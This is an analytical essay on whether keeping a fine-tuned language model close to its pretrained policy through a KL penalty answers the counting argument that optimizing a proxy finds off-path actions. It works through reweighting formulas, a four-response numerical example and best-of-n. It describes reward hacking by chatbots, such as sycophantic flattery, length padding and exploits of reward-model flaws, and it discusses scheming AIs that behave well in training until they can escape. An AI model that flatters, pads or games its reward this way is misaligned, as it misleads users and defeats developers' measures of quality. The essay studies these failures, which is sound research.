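# Does Staying Close to a Pretrained Policy Answer the Counting Argument About Proxies?

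## The counting argument about proxies and the reply from staying close

In machine learning, a proxy is a measurable quantity that developers optimize in place of a goal they cannot measure directly. Proxies are also common outside computing. In *Against Proxy Optimization*, forthcoming in a philosophy journal, Neth mentions test scores for education, step counts for health and citation counts for good research. The hazard of optimizing a proxy is known as Goodhart's law: a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target.

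The counting argument about proxies is that there are many ways to raise a measure and most of them bypass the goal behind it, so a strong optimizer will probably bypass the goal too. One reply is that language models are a special case, because their training starts from a model that already imitates human writing and does not change that model very much.

### A chatbot trained on ratings

A company might ask users to rate its chatbot's answers. Its true goal is good answers, meaning accurate ones that help the person who asked. The proxy is the rating, which the company can record. The company is relying on an intended causal path in which the answer improves, the user notices, and the rating goes up.

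Users also give higher ratings to answers that agree with them, or that are long and look thorough. Flattery and padding are off-path actions, because a chatbot can use them to raise its ratings without improving its answers. Garrabrant's *Goodhart Taxonomy* calls this failure causal Goodhart, in which someone intervenes to raise the measure through a mechanism that does not involve the goal, and the goal fails to rise with it.

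The chatbot starts as a pretrained language model, a network that has learned to predict the next piece of text in a very large body of writing. Developers usually train it further on example conversations, which is called supervised fine-tuning. The model at this point is the base policy. For each prompt, a policy gives a probability distribution over all possible responses.

Human raters are too slow to score every answer during training, so developers train a second network, the reward model, to predict which answers people prefer. In the next stage, reinforcement learning (RL) fine-tuning, the chatbot repeatedly samples responses, the reward model scores them, and the training algorithm adjusts the chatbot's weights to make high-scoring responses more probable. When the scores derive from human preferences, the whole procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF).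 The reward model's score is a proxy for human ratings, which are themselves a proxy for quality. Researchers study the gap by comparing the proxy reward with the ideal metric it approximates, which *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) calls the gold reward.

To say how far training has moved the chatbot, researchers use the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. In words: draw responses from the optimized policy, ask of each one how many times more probable it is now than it was under the base policy, take the natural logarithm of that ratio, and average. In symbols, for a prompt x,

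KL(π ‖ π₀) = Σ π(y|x) · ln [ π(y|x) / π₀(y|x) ]

where π is the optimized policy, π₀ is the base policy, and the sum runs over all responses y. The unit is the nat, and the value is zero only when the two policies agree. Suppose the base policy flatters the user in 10% of its responses and the optimized policy in 50%, with everything else in proportion. The divergence is 0.5 · ln(0.5/0.1) + 0.5 · ln(0.5/0.9), or about 0.51 nats.

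Many training setups maximize expected reward minus a penalty, β times the KL divergence from a reference model, so a smaller β lets the model drift further. *Best-of-N through the Smoothing Lens* (2025) gives this objective with the supervised fine-tuned model as the reference, though its β is the inverse of the one here.

Flattery and padding both occur in practice, though the quality of the evidence varies. In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, a model then used in ChatGPT, that made it conspicuously sycophantic. OpenAI (2025), in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, reported that the update had added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. This case is close to the running example, but it isn't a clean test, because OpenAI described the signal as often useful and suspected that several changes had combined to cause the problem. In a passage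 that Willison (2025) reproduced on his blog, OpenAI wrote that these changes "weakened the influence of our primary reward signal". The research evidence is also limited. According to *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026), most of the earlier evidence that preference training strengthens sycophancy is observational, and often cannot separate the effect of the learned reward from that of the optimization algorithm.

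The evidence on padding is firmer. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) ranks exploiting writing style, especially length, as the most common form of reward hacking, which is behavior that earns proxy reward without achieving the intended task. *Brevity is the Soul of Inference Efficiency* (2026) reports that Singhal and colleagues (2024) reproduced most of RLHF's improvement over supervised fine-tuning with a reward based only on length.

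*Tackling Length Inflation Without Trade-offs* (2026) reports that a standard RL algorithm doubled the average length of the model Qwen3-8B's answers on a chat benchmark, from 1,171 to 2,343 tokens (the word pieces that language models read and write). Training with a reward rescaled to discourage length raised the same model's benchmark score from 77.2 to 92.8 and kept its average answer at 1,178 tokens. So the model could make large gains without padding its answers, but standard training still led it to pad them.

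### The argument in premises

Stated for proxies, the counting argument has three premises and a conclusion.

1. Many of the actions open to the optimizer would raise the proxy.
2. Only a small share of those actions raise it by first improving the true goal.
3. The action that the optimizer selects is like a random draw from the actions that raise the proxy.
4. So the selected action is probably off-path.

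The argument usually concerns strong optimizers because strength enlarges the set in the first premise. A chatbot that can only reword its answers can raise its ratings with compliments, length and a confident tone. If it could also run code on the company's servers, it could edit the file that stores the ratings. The argument supposes that these additions are mostly off-path, since the chatbot could already give good answers.

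Similar arguments exist about what AI systems come to want, as opposed to what they do. The online companion to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a 2025 book by Yudkowsky and Soares, says that an AI might pursue something besides its training target because "there are many ways to perform well in training." An AI trained to paint a barn red might end up preferring smooth arm movements, approving looks or bright colors. AI 2027's *AI Goals Forecast*, from a group that publishes scenarios of AI development, makes the same point about proxies and raises the obvious objection: the intended goals would also earn high reward, so why would training not arrive at one of those? The objection challenges the third premise, because giving better answers is one way to raise a rating, and counting the alternatives does not show that training will miss it.

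The conclusion also doesn't imply that optimization lowers the true goal, because an off-path action need not make anything worse. Adding a compliment before a correct explanation raises the rating for a bad reason, but the explanation stays correct and the true goal stays level. Showing that optimization lowers the true goal requires a further premise about harm, for instance that padding uses up the reader's time or that agreeing with the reader takes the place of correcting them.

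### The indifference objection

The best-known attack on this form of reasoning is *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom* (Belrose and Pope, 2024). It parodies the reasoning by applying it to overfitting, in which a network memorizes its training examples and fails on new ones. In the parody, a network must implement a fairly specific function to generalize, while a network that overfits can do almost anything on inputs it has not seen. There are therefore "more" networks that overfit, so we should expect training to produce one.

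Belrose and Pope's numerical example is a network that Caballero and colleagues (2022) trained to add four-digit numbers. There are 10,000² = 100 million pairs of inputs and 19,999 possible sums, which makes 19,999^100,000,000 ≈ 1.10 × 10^430,100,828 functions from pairs to sums. The training set held 992 problems, and about 2.75 × 10^430,096,561 functions fit it perfectly. A function drawn evenly from these would get roughly one unseen problem in 20,000 right. The share of functions that get more than half of the unseen problems right was too small for the high-precision software they tried. Real networks nevertheless learn to add, and wider networks, which can express more functions and so more bad ones, usually generalize better than narrow ones. Training therefore does not draw evenly from the functions that fit its data.

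Belrose and Pope trace the error to the principle of indifference, the rule that possible outcomes should get equal probability when nothing favors one over another. The rule works for dice because people make them to land evenly on six faces. But the same rule implies that dice will often come to rest on a corner if we apply it to their orientation in space, and that every event has a 50% chance if we apply it to "either it happens or it doesn't".

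Bertrand's paradox, a standard example that they cite, shows that "at random" has no meaning until someone specifies how the random choice is made. Suppose a chord is drawn at random across a circle. The probability that it is longer than the side of an equilateral triangle inscribed in the circle is 1/3 if one picks the two endpoints at random, 1/2 if one picks a point along a random radius and draws the chord through it at a right angle, and 1/4 if one picks the chord's midpoint at random within the disk.

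The chatbot's options have this problem. If we list them as "improve the answer", "flatter the user", "pad the text" and "sound more confident", an even draw goes off-path three times in four. If we split "improve the answer" into a few hundred specific improvements, such as correcting the date, adding the missing step or fixing the bug in the code, an even draw nearly always goes on-path. Splitting flattery by its many possible wordings then makes most draws go off-path again. The "small share" of proxy-raising actions in the second premise is therefore undefined until each action has a probability.

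One can try to save the count by moving it up a level and claiming that almost every reasonable way of dividing the options leaves the on-path ones with little. That is an even draw over ways of dividing, and it inherits the defect. Turner (2024), in *Many arguments for AI x-risk are wrong*, makes a related complaint about what people count. Training adjusts a network's parameters, and many different parameter settings can implement the same function, so a count of functions is a count of the wrong things. A repaired argument, he thinks, would have to estimate what volume of parameter space leads to each kind of behavior, which is much harder than counting functions. (Giving the options unequal weights is the natural repair, and a KL penalty turns out to supply weights of a definite kind.)

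### From scheming goals to proxy-raising actions

Belrose and Pope were writing about scheming, not proxies. In scheming, training produces an AI system with ulterior goals that behaves well only until it can escape and gain power. The argument they attack comes from a report by Carlsmith (2023), *Scheming AIs*, which sets it out before expressing doubts about it. According to the argument, only fairly specific goals lead a non-schemer to high reward, whereas almost any long-term goal gives a schemer a reason to play along during training, so there are more schemers for training to find.

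Only some of the criticism applies to proxies. Much of the essay disputes whether an AI system contains a goal, separable from its behavior, that anyone could count. That dispute does not arise for the chatbot, because flattery is a kind of output, and a developer can sample a thousand responses and count how many flatter.

The overfitting parody only partly applies here. In the addition task, the training labels were correct sums, so a network that found the pattern in its labels had found addition. But if raters favor long answers, a reward model's labels contain a different real pattern, "longer is better", and a network that learns it will generalize by padding its answers to questions that weren't in its training data. The tendency of networks to generalize is therefore evidence against the even draw in the third premise, but it doesn't ensure that the habit they generalize is on-path.

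A commenter on Belrose and Pope's essay raised a case that shows how much an agent's learned behavior depends on which strategies the training signal can distinguish. Langosco and colleagues (2023) trained an agent to collect a coin in a video game where the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level. The agent learned to go right, whether or not the coin was there. Moving the coin to random places in only a couple of percent of training episodes fixed this. Counting possible strategies cannot predict both outcomes, because a vast number of strange strategies fit the training episodes in both cases.

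Belrose and Pope also describe an off-path action in a thought experiment about a hospital. A planning system uses a language model to generate N surgical plans and a classifier to estimate the odds that each will lead to a malpractice suit, then picks the plan with the lowest odds. They argue that if N is enormous, the system will find plans that fool the classifier, such as telling staff to clean a surgical room constantly and never operate, rather than start plotting against the hospital.

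This is plausible as a point about scheming. But in the example, every candidate plan came from a language model, and the resulting hospital still scores extremely well on lawsuits while treating nobody, which is the outcome to fear if the counting argument about proxies is right. The procedure is a case of best-of-n, which samples n responses from the base policy and keeps the one with the highest proxy score. The example is imaginary, so it provides no measurements, but it does suggest that someone can reject the counting argument for scheming entirely and still expect off-path actions from strong selection on a proxy.

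### Carlsmith's hazy count

Carlsmith shares much of the objection. He calls the inference from "more schemers" to "probably a schemer" the strict counting argument, and says it is not clear to him how to make sense of it. Borrowing an example from Ben Garfinkel, he points out that people build cars even though most arrangements of car parts are not cars. Counting the possible outcomes leaves out how powerfully a process can select among them.

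He illustrates this with invented numbers, supposing that there are 2^100 schemer-like goals for every other goal. If one step of gradient descent, the procedure that adjusts a network's weights, can cut the space of goals in half, then a hundred such steps cancel the whole ratio, and a hundred is a small number for a very large training run. The same arithmetic applies to flattery. A modest amount of training would overcome even an astronomical surplus of off-path actions, provided that the training signal rewards the on-path ones more. That condition is doubtful for the chatbot, because its training signal is the rating, which rewards both.

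Carlsmith keeps a looser version, the "hazy counting argument". There seem to be many ways for a model to be a schemer and still get high reward, so the possibility deserves substantive weight unless there is some strong additional story about why training will not select one. He compares this to guessing where a man named Bob went to eat. If Bob's area has ten Chinese restaurants for every Mexican one, the ratio seems relevant, but it does not settle the matter, since Bob may simply prefer Mexican food. Carlsmith concedes that the argument is unprincipled and informal, but says it still moves him.

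Belrose and Pope reply that the hazy version is indifference reasoning again, applied to an even vaguer list of "ways". They say a hazy argument for overfitting would have sounded just as reasonable, and its conclusion was false. This seems to dismiss the argument too quickly, because a sensible forecast can turn out wrong, and it may have been sensible to give overfitting substantial weight before anyone had trained large networks. The later discovery that networks generalize should lower one's credence in another bad outcome only if the same bias in training also works against that outcome. The bias evidently doesn't work well enough against padding, since the model in the Qwen3-8B run produced longer answers despite having every opportunity to improve them in other ways.

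Applied to proxies, the hazy counting argument is that there are many ways to raise a rating without improving the answers, so we should take seriously the possibility that training will find one unless we have a good explanation of why it won't. The argument doesn't give a probability for this outcome. For language models, the explanation people most often offer is that the trained policy stays close to the base policy.

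### The reply from closeness

Gyges writes in *Counting Arguments and AI* that "We are not drawing at random, we are searching from where we are." The essay compares arguments that count possible minds with the creationist argument that a working protein is too improbable to have arisen, because nearly all amino-acid sequences do nothing. Evolution modifies existing proteins, so it never had to pick a sequence out of the whole space. For example, the proteins for green and red color vision are about 96% similar, and getting one from the other is far easier than assembling either from scratch. AI development likewise makes modest changes to existing systems that learned from human data. Gyges is arguing against predictions of human extinction, but the same reasoning applies just as well to proxies, as follows.

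1. Optimization starts at a base policy, which learned its behavior from human writing.
2. The optimized policy stays near the base policy, because of a KL penalty, small gradient steps or light fine-tuning.
3. Behavior near the base policy is mostly on-path.
4. So the optimizer stays on-path.

The first premise simply describes how developers train chatbots. The second is an empirical claim about particular training runs, and the methods it names do not all restrain the same thing. A KL penalty acts on the probabilities of responses, while small gradient steps limit how much the weights change at each update. The intuition behind the third premise is that people mostly respond to questions by trying to answer them. A model of human writing will therefore put far more probability on a helpful explanation than on an attempt to edit the ratings file. If the model stays close to that distribution,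 the exotic items no longer belong on the counting argument's list.

However, a good starting point does not by itself protect the true goal. *Constructing Goodhart* considers a factory that tries to make more nails. If its starting mould is random and happens to produce giant, useless nails, shrinking the mould both increases the number of nails and makes them better. Real factories start with moulds that someone has already improved, so improving one measure tends to make something else worse.

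Neth gives a small model that leads to the same conclusion. Two features, x and y, matter equally, so true utility is x + y. Resources limit them to points where 2^x + 2^y is at most 20 and neither is negative, and the proxy is x alone. Maximizing the proxy leads to x ≈ 4.25 and y = 0, where true utility is about 4.25. That is a slight gain from a start at (2, 2), where true utility is 4, but a serious loss from a start at (3, 3), where it is 6.

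The same model also gives some support to staying close. At (3, 3) some resources are still unused, so x can rise to about 3.58 before y has to fall, which raises true utility to 6.58. An optimizer that stopped there would do well, but one that continued to the maximum would not. A pretrained chatbot resembles this better start, so much depends on how far the policy moves from it and in which direction.

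How much the reply has to prove depends on what kind of reply it is. The philosopher John Pollock distinguished two ways of defeating an argument. Suppose a wall looks red, and you conclude that it is red. If you then learn that a red lamp is shining on it, you have an undercutting defeater. The wall's appearance no longer supports your conclusion, though the wall may still be red. If instead the painter tells you that the wall is white, you have a rebutting defeater, which is a reason to believe that your conclusion is false.

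As an undercutting defeater, the reply from closeness attacks only the counting argument's assumption of a random draw. Training starts from a highly uneven distribution over responses and stays near it, so the number of off-path actions in some abstract list is little evidence of which action training selects. This version needs the reply's first two premises and almost nothing from the third. It also establishes less, because without the counting argument the probability of flattery depends on the other evidence and may be high. In his memo on scheming, Turner says that he is showing existing arguments to be invalid, not offering a positive argument that alignment is easy. He considers only pretraining followed by light RLHF and excludes systems that developers deliberately train to act autonomously. Belrose and Pope go further and end with a credence in spontaneous scheming of "perhaps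 0.1% or less". An undercutting defeater alone cannot support that figure, and they also rely on separate claims about the biases of neural network training.

Read as a rebutting defeater, the reply is the claim that training on the proxy will probably raise it by the intended causal path. That claim depends entirely on the third premise, and the word "mostly" becomes a problem because optimization doesn't sample the neighborhood of the base policy evenly, any more than it samples the space of all actions evenly. It favors whatever scores well there. A base policy that flatters one user in ten is mostly on-path. Raising that rate to one in two takes a KL divergence of only about half a nat from the base policy, as calculated above, and if the reward model prefers flattery, the higher reward favors that change. Staying close may keep the ratings file out of reach, but flattery and padding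 are habits of human writing that the base policy has from the start.

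## What optimization with a KL penalty selects

The counting argument and the reply from closeness disagree about which actions training is likely to select. One common training objective is expected reward minus β times the KL divergence from the base policy. The policy that maximizes it has an exact form, in which each response's base probability is multiplied by a factor that grows exponentially with its reward. A response can be common under this policy because it was common under the base policy or because it scores very well, and β determines how much extra reward makes up for being rare.

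### The reweighting formula

Fix a prompt, and write r(y) for the proxy reward of a response y. The objective is

J(π) = Σ π(y) · r(y) − β · Σ π(y) · ln [ π(y) / π₀(y) ]

where the first sum is the expected reward and the second is the KL divergence. If β were zero, the best policy would give the single highest-scoring response every time. Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, call this distribution collapse. They point out that even a perfect measure of human preferences would not prevent it, because any probability spent on the second-best response lowers the average.

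To find the best policy when β is positive, write r(y) as β · ln exp(r(y)/β), which is the same number, and merge the two sums:

J(π) = −β · Σ π(y) · ln [ π(y) / ( π₀(y) · exp(r(y)/β) ) ]

The quantity π₀(y) · exp(r(y)/β) is not a probability distribution, since it generally doesn't sum to one over all responses. Call its sum Z and divide by it:

π*(y) = π₀(y) · exp(r(y)/β) / Z

The objective then becomes

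J(π) = β · ln Z − β · KL(π ‖ π*)

The first term is the same for every policy. The divergence in the second term is zero when π equals π* and positive otherwise, so π* is the unique best policy. *Agentic Monte Carlo* (2026) gives the same proof for an agent's whole trajectory, the sequence of states it passes through. The formula therefore applies to a system that runs commands on a server as well as to a chatbot that writes one reply.

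Taking logarithms shows that r(y) − β · ln [π*(y)/π₀(y)] has the same value for every response. A high-scoring response therefore gains probability until the penalty on that gain offsets its advantage in reward.

The formula also keeps a response's probability at zero if its base probability is zero, however well it scores. But a language model's output layer gives every possible text some probability above zero, so the penalty can make an exploit rare but can't exclude it.

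### Four kinds of response

An invented example shows how the two factors interact. Suppose the chatbot's responses to some request fall into four kinds. Most are ordinary. Some are better, and the reward model scores them higher. Some are padded, which raises the score slightly but adds nothing for the user. About one in 10,000 exploits a flaw in the reward model, getting a very high score and doing real harm. The table gives the optimum for three values of β.

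| | Proxy reward | True value | Base policy | β = 2 | β = 1 | β = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0 | 0 | 90% | 83.8% | 60.7% | 0.1% |
| Better | 1 | 1 | 8% | 12.3% | 14.7% | 0.07% |
| Padded | 1.2 | 0 | 1.99% | 3.4% | 4.5% | 0.02% |
| Exploit | 8 | −5 | 0.01% | 0.5% | 20.1% | 99.8% |
| Expected proxy reward | | | 0.10 | 0.20 | 1.81 | 7.99 |
| Expected true value | | | 0.08 | 0.10 | −0.86 | −4.99 |
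| KL from base (nats) | | | 0 | 0.03 | 1.42 | 9.18 |

For β = 1, each group's weight is its base probability times exp(r), and dividing by the sum of the weights gives the probabilities in the column. The exploit's factor is e⁸, or about 2,981, so its weight is 0.0001 · 2,981 ≈ 0.298. The ordinary responses keep a weight of 0.9, the better ones get 0.08 · 2.718 ≈ 0.217, and the padded ones get 0.0199 · 3.320 ≈ 0.066. The weights sum to about 1.48, so the exploit's probability is 0.298 / 1.48, or about 20%.

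At β = 2, staying close to the pretrained policy seems to work. The policy has moved only 0.03 nats, better answers are about 50% more common, and the expected true value has risen from 0.08 to about 0.10. The exploit now appears in one response in 200, fifty times as often as before, but the extra good answers outweigh it. Halving β squares the factor that multiplies each response's probability before normalization. This factor rises from about 55 to 2,981 for the exploit but only from 1.65 to 2.72 for the better answers, and the expected true value falls to −0.86. A developer who saw only the proxy would see it improve each time β was lowered.

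A penalty is strong or weak only relative to the scale of the rewards, since halving β has the same effect on the optimum as doubling every reward. If the exploit scored 16 instead of 8, it would make up about 22% of the responses even at β = 2. Developers have to choose β without knowing how highly an undiscovered exploit would score. This is one reason that heavy-tailed reward errors, whose probability falls off slowly as they get larger, cause so much trouble.

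### Reward as evidence

Korbak, Perez and Buckley read the formula as Bayes' rule. The base policy is the prior, the factor exp(r(y)/β) is the weight of the evidence, and π* is the posterior, the distribution that results from updating the prior on that evidence. The reading is easiest to see when one compares two responses, because Z then cancels. He, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *GARDO*, a paper on training image generators, give the ratio:

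π*(y₁) / π*(y₂) = [ π₀(y₁) / π₀(y₂) ] · exp( (r(y₁) − r(y₂)) / β )

In the example, the base policy makes ordinary responses 9,000 times as likely as exploits. At β = 1 the evidence favors exploits by a factor of 2,981, so the posterior odds are about one exploit to three ordinary responses. This matches the 20% and 61% in the table.

How developers build the reward determines what it is evidence of. Korbak and colleagues consider a reward equal to the log probability that a text is inoffensive. With β = 1, the optimum is the base policy conditioned on its text being inoffensive, which is what the developers wanted. A reward model trained on ratings instead provides evidence about what raters would approve of. If it greatly overrates some kind of response, the posterior puts a lot of probability on such responses, because the optimizer has updated correctly on misleading evidence.

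Korbak and colleagues distinguish two ways fine-tuning can fail: the target distribution may not capture what people want, or training may not reach the target. The exploits at β = 1 are part of the target distribution, so an algorithm that optimized more accurately would come closer to producing one exploit in five responses. A larger β would reduce the exploits by making the policy less responsive to all the evidence, good and bad. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) describes the update under strong penalties as modest.

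Belrose and Pope cite the Bayesian result in a footnote to *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*. They say the classifier's scores in their hospital example act less like the system's true goal and more like an update on the language model's prior over plans. This is a fair objection to treating the system as a single-minded minimizer of lawsuits, but it doesn't show that the plans will be good, because the posterior depends on how far the scores can be trusted as well as on the prior.

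### From an even count to a weighted one

The same footnote also mentions RL with an entropy bonus. Entropy measures how evenly a distribution spreads its probability, so the bonus encourages the policy to spread probability over many responses. Belrose and Pope note that this too is Bayesian inference, with a uniform prior over all possible actions. If there are N possible responses, the KL divergence from the uniform distribution is ln N minus the policy's entropy, so penalizing that divergence is equivalent to rewarding entropy. The optimal policy is then proportional to exp(r(y)/β) alone.

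With a uniform prior, the number of high-scoring responses matters as the counting argument supposes. If a thousand off-path responses and one on-path response get the same reward, the optimal policy goes off-path a thousand times as often. Training from a language model with a KL penalty replaces the uniform prior with π₀. Under this objective, the counting argument and the reply from closeness therefore differ only in their priors.

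In the four-type example, three kinds of response score higher than ordinary answers, but only better answers do so by the intended causal path. Better answers make up one third of the higher-scoring responses if we count each kind equally, but 80% (0.08 out of 0.10) if we weight the kinds by base probability. A filter that accepted all three kinds and rejected ordinary answers would also give 80%, because filtering keeps the base proportions among the responses it accepts. With graded rewards, the exponential factor also changes the share, which falls to 76% at β = 2, 37% at β = 1 and less than 0.1% at β = 0.5.

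The weights also give the second premise of the counting argument a definite meaning, which it lacked when the options could be relisted at will. Suppose someone divides the padded responses into 199 varieties, each with a base probability of 0.0001 and the same reward as before. Their probabilities still add up to 0.0199, and the optimum doesn't change. The number of options matters only through their total base probability. A million different exploits with a base probability of one in ten billion each would together have the same base probability, 0.0001, as the single exploit in the table.

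Defenders of the counting argument can accept all this and say that a weighted count is still a count. Two commenters on Belrose and Pope's essay debated this point. One argued that counting works for a lottery only because every ticket has the same chance. Suppose instead that a biased coin has come up heads 600 times in 1,000 flips. Almost all possible guesses about its bias are wrong, but a guess close to 0.6 is very probably right, so counting the wrong guesses is no use. The other replied that one can count in such cases too, "You just multiply the number by the relative probability of the event." On this view, a counting argument always needed some measure over the options, and most of an AI's possible goals are still misaligned under every measure that seems reasonable.

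The alignment researchers Evan Hubinger and John Wentworth also defended corrected versions of the count in those comments. One participant, drawing on Hubinger's comment, explained why a proper count need not predict overfitting. Simple behavior takes few bits to specify and leaves the remaining bits free to take any value, so more bit strings implement simple behavior than complicated behavior. Counting strings therefore already favors simple behavior, which tends to generalize.

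The commenter who had raised the coin example still objected that the name is confusing if any correct use of probability is a counting argument, and that it is unclear what counting adds once the weights are in place.

The four-type example shows that each side is partly right. The proxy version of the counting argument can be restated as the claim that most of the weighted probability of proxy-raising actions lies off-path. That claim is true at β = 1 and false at β = 2. The options are the same in both cases, so we can't determine whether the claim is true by counting the ways to raise the proxy. Making the weighted argument requires estimates of base probabilities and rewards, and so does using the reply from closeness as positive evidence of good behavior.

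A commenter on *Counting Arguments in AI Safety*, a May 2026 post, reasons in much the same way about whether a superintelligent AI would be friendly to humans. The commenter gives a random network an extremely small chance of being friendly, then raises it to about 20% for a network built from a pretrained base and to perhaps 50% after further training. The commenter says these numbers are only illustrations and that "almost all the work" lies in finding out how the details of training change the distribution. With an adjustment that large, the original count has almost no bearing on the result.

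The reward factor deserves as much attention as the prior. Commenting on a copy of *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*, Matthew Barnett raised the possibility that training might reward AI systems that scheme over honest ones, which he found a more plausible worry than the counting argument. Belrose answered that she saw no need to address this possibility without a concrete proposal for how it might happen. Even if that reply works for scheming, it doesn't work for proxies, because raters' preference for flattery and length is concrete and well known.

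### The price of a rare behavior

The ratio formula gives the reward at which a rare behavior becomes as common as ordinary behavior. Let p be the rare behavior's base probability, and suppose ordinary behavior has most of the rest. Setting the ratio to one and solving for the difference in reward gives

reward advantage needed ≈ β · ln(1/p)

For the exploit, with p = 0.0001, this is about 9.2β (9.1β using the exact ordinary share of 0.9). The exploit's advantage of 8 is slightly too small at β = 1, but the exploit overtakes ordinary behavior once β drops below about 0.88. Even at β = 1, its 20% share can do serious damage.

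Because the rule uses a logarithm, the reward advantage a behavior needs to become common grows slowly as the behavior gets rarer. A base policy that flatters one user in ten will flatter about half of them after optimization if flattery scores roughly 2.3β higher than ordinary answers. The exploit is a thousand times rarer than flattery but needs only four times the advantage. A behavior with a base probability of one in a trillion needs about 28β. Even Carlsmith's invented ratio of 2^100 corresponds to an advantage of only 69β, so a large enough flaw in the reward can overcome a very large surplus of good behavior.

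The same logarithm also appears in the KL divergence. Suppose the policy shows only the rare behavior and keeps the relative proportions of the different responses within it. Each of those responses is now 1/p times as likely as before, so the average log ratio is ln(1/p). Making the exploit certain therefore costs 9.2 nats, and no policy that always shows it can cost less. If the policy shows it with probability q instead, the minimum cost is

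q · ln(q/p) + (1 − q) · ln [ (1 − q)/(1 − p) ]

If the exploit rises from 0.01% to 1% of responses, the KL divergence from the pretrained policy is about 0.04 nats. At 20% of responses it is 1.3 nats, and at 50% it is 3.9. The first hundredfold increase adds very little because KL divergence averages over responses, and a large change in a small fraction of them barely moves the average.

The reward advantage needed to offset a low base probability is the same for good and bad behavior. An unusually insightful answer with a base probability of one in 10,000 needs the same advantage as the exploit. He, Ye and colleagues make this complaint about image generators. If two images earn the same reward but one is much rarer under the reference model, that image stays much rarer after optimization, even when it is the sort of new result the developers hoped to find.

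Their remedy is to apply the penalty only to suspicious images. They compare each image's proxy score with its standing under two other reward models, and penalize the roughly 10% of each batch whose proxy scores look most inflated. Ordinary training on one of their proxies, which rewards legible text, produced readable signs in noisy, unrealistic pictures with blurry backgrounds. According to He and colleagues, penalizing this small group was enough to prevent reward hacking. If so, much of the protection came from the other reward models, which supply information about quality that distance from the reference model does not.

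He and colleagues also replace the reference model from time to time with a recent copy of the model in training, so that the penalty doesn't hold back later progress. The penalty then measures distance from the new reference. If training reaches the optimum at β = 2, and the developers then take that policy as the new reference and repeat the process, the two exponential factors multiply and the final policy is the β = 1 optimum for the original reference. In the four-type example, the first round raises the expected true value to 0.10 and the second lowers it to −0.86. Each round moves the policy a fairly small distance, 0.03 and then 0.58 nats, but the final policy is 1.42 nats from the original base, so whether a model has stayed close depends on which reference is used.

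### Best-of-n

Best-of-n, which keeps the highest-scoring of n samples, has no β and changes no weights in the network, but its KL divergence also has a simple formula. Rank every possible response by its score, and let u be the fraction of the base policy's probability that lies below it, so that u = 0.99 marks the start of the top one percent. Assume that no two responses tie. The best of n draws falls below u only if all n of them do, which happens with probability uⁿ. Differentiating gives n · uⁿ⁻¹, the factor by which selection multiplies the probability of a response at rank u. The KL divergence is the average logarithm of that factor under the new distribution:

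KL = ∫₀¹ n · uⁿ⁻¹ · ln(n · uⁿ⁻¹) du = ln n − (n − 1)/n

The rewards do not appear in the formula, so the divergence depends only on n. It is about 5.9 nats for n = 1,000 and about 10.0 nats for n = 60,000. For large n, each doubling of the samples adds about 0.69 nats. If responses can tie and the procedure breaks ties at random, the formula gives an upper bound on the divergence.

In the four-type example, best-of-n selects an exploit whenever the samples include one. That happens about 9.5% of the time with 1,000 samples and 99.8% of the time with 60,000. Sampling from the unmodified model is enough to find exploits, since 60,000 draws contain six on average.

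Outside the 9.5% of cases where best-of-n selects an exploit, it differs from the KL-penalized optimum because it uses only the order of the scores. A padded response is practically certain to be among the 1,000 samples, and its score of 1.2 beats the 1 given to better answers, so best-of-n selects padding in almost all the remaining cases. The expected true value of best-of-n is about −0.48. The β = 1 optimum produces padding in only 4.5% of responses, since a 0.2 advantage in reward has little effect on the exponential factor.

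Using only the ranking of the scores, as best-of-n does, can also help. With ten samples, best-of-n selects a better answer 47% of the time, a padded one 18% of the time and an exploit only 0.1% of the time. The expected true value rises to 0.46. The KL divergence is at most 1.40 nats, about the same as the 1.42 nats of the β = 1 optimum, where the expected true value is −0.86. Best-of-n can't multiply any response's probability by more than n, so ten samples can raise the exploit's probability at most tenfold, while the β = 1 optimum multiplies it by about 2,000. Therefore, even with the same base policy and proxy, the distance from the base policy doesn't determine the expected true value.

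### Why early gains need only correlation

The reweighting formula also shows why true value rose before it fell in the table. Write λ for 1/β, so that λ starts at zero, where the policy equals the base policy, and grows as the penalty weakens. Let V(y) be the true value of a response. The expected true value under the optimum is

E[V] = Σ π*(y) · V(y), with π*(y) = π₀(y) · exp(λ · r(y)) / Z

As λ grows, the logarithm of each response's probability changes at the rate r(y) − E[r], because ln Z grows at the rate E[r]. Responses that score above the current average gain probability, and the others lose it. The expected true value therefore changes at the rate

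dE[V]/dλ = Σ π*(y) · V(y) · ( r(y) − E[r] ) = Cov(r, V)

This is the covariance of the proxy reward and the true value under the current policy. It is positive when responses with above-average proxy reward tend to have above-average true value.

Replacing V with the proxy turns the covariance into the proxy's variance. Variance is never negative, so weakening the penalty always raises the expected proxy reward, unless every response scores the same. The expected true value can fall, because the covariance between V and the proxy can be negative.

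In the four-type example, the covariance starts at about +0.07. It is positive because better answers are 800 times as common as exploits and so contribute more to it. As the penalty weakens, the exploits' contribution grows much faster, and the covariance reaches zero at β ≈ 2.5, when exploits make up about one response in 400. The expected true value peaks there at 0.102. At β = 2 the expected true value is falling but still higher than under the base policy, and at β = 1 the covariance is about −6.3. Someone who measured the covariance only at the start would correctly predict that the expected true value first rises, but could miss the later decline.

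Korbak and colleagues say their account had yet to explain why, as Bai and colleagues (2022) found, expected reward during RLHF rises roughly in proportion to the square root of the KL divergence. The variance result suggests an explanation. Near the base policy, the gain in reward is about λ times the variance and the divergence is about half of λ² times the variance, so the gain is proportional to the square root of the divergence. The relation also holds further from the base policy if the variance stays constant. This explains the experiments only if the policies that training passes through resemble the optima for a steadily weaker penalty, which the derivation does not show.

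A positive covariance requires only that the proxy and the true value tend to rise together among the responses the policy gives now. Suppose half of the base policy's answers are careful, and careful answers tend to be longer: 30% of all answers are careful and long, 20% careful and short, 10% careless and long, and 40% careless and short. True value depends only on care, but the proxy measures length. The covariance is 0.3 − 0.5 · 0.4 = 0.1, so rewarding length raises the share of careful answers. As the penalty weakens, that share rises from 50% toward 75%, the share of long answers that are careful, but never exceeds it.

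Those gains are real, and users would notice them. They arose because the optimizer moved probability toward long answers, which in this base policy happened to be the careful ones, and not because length itself made any answer better.

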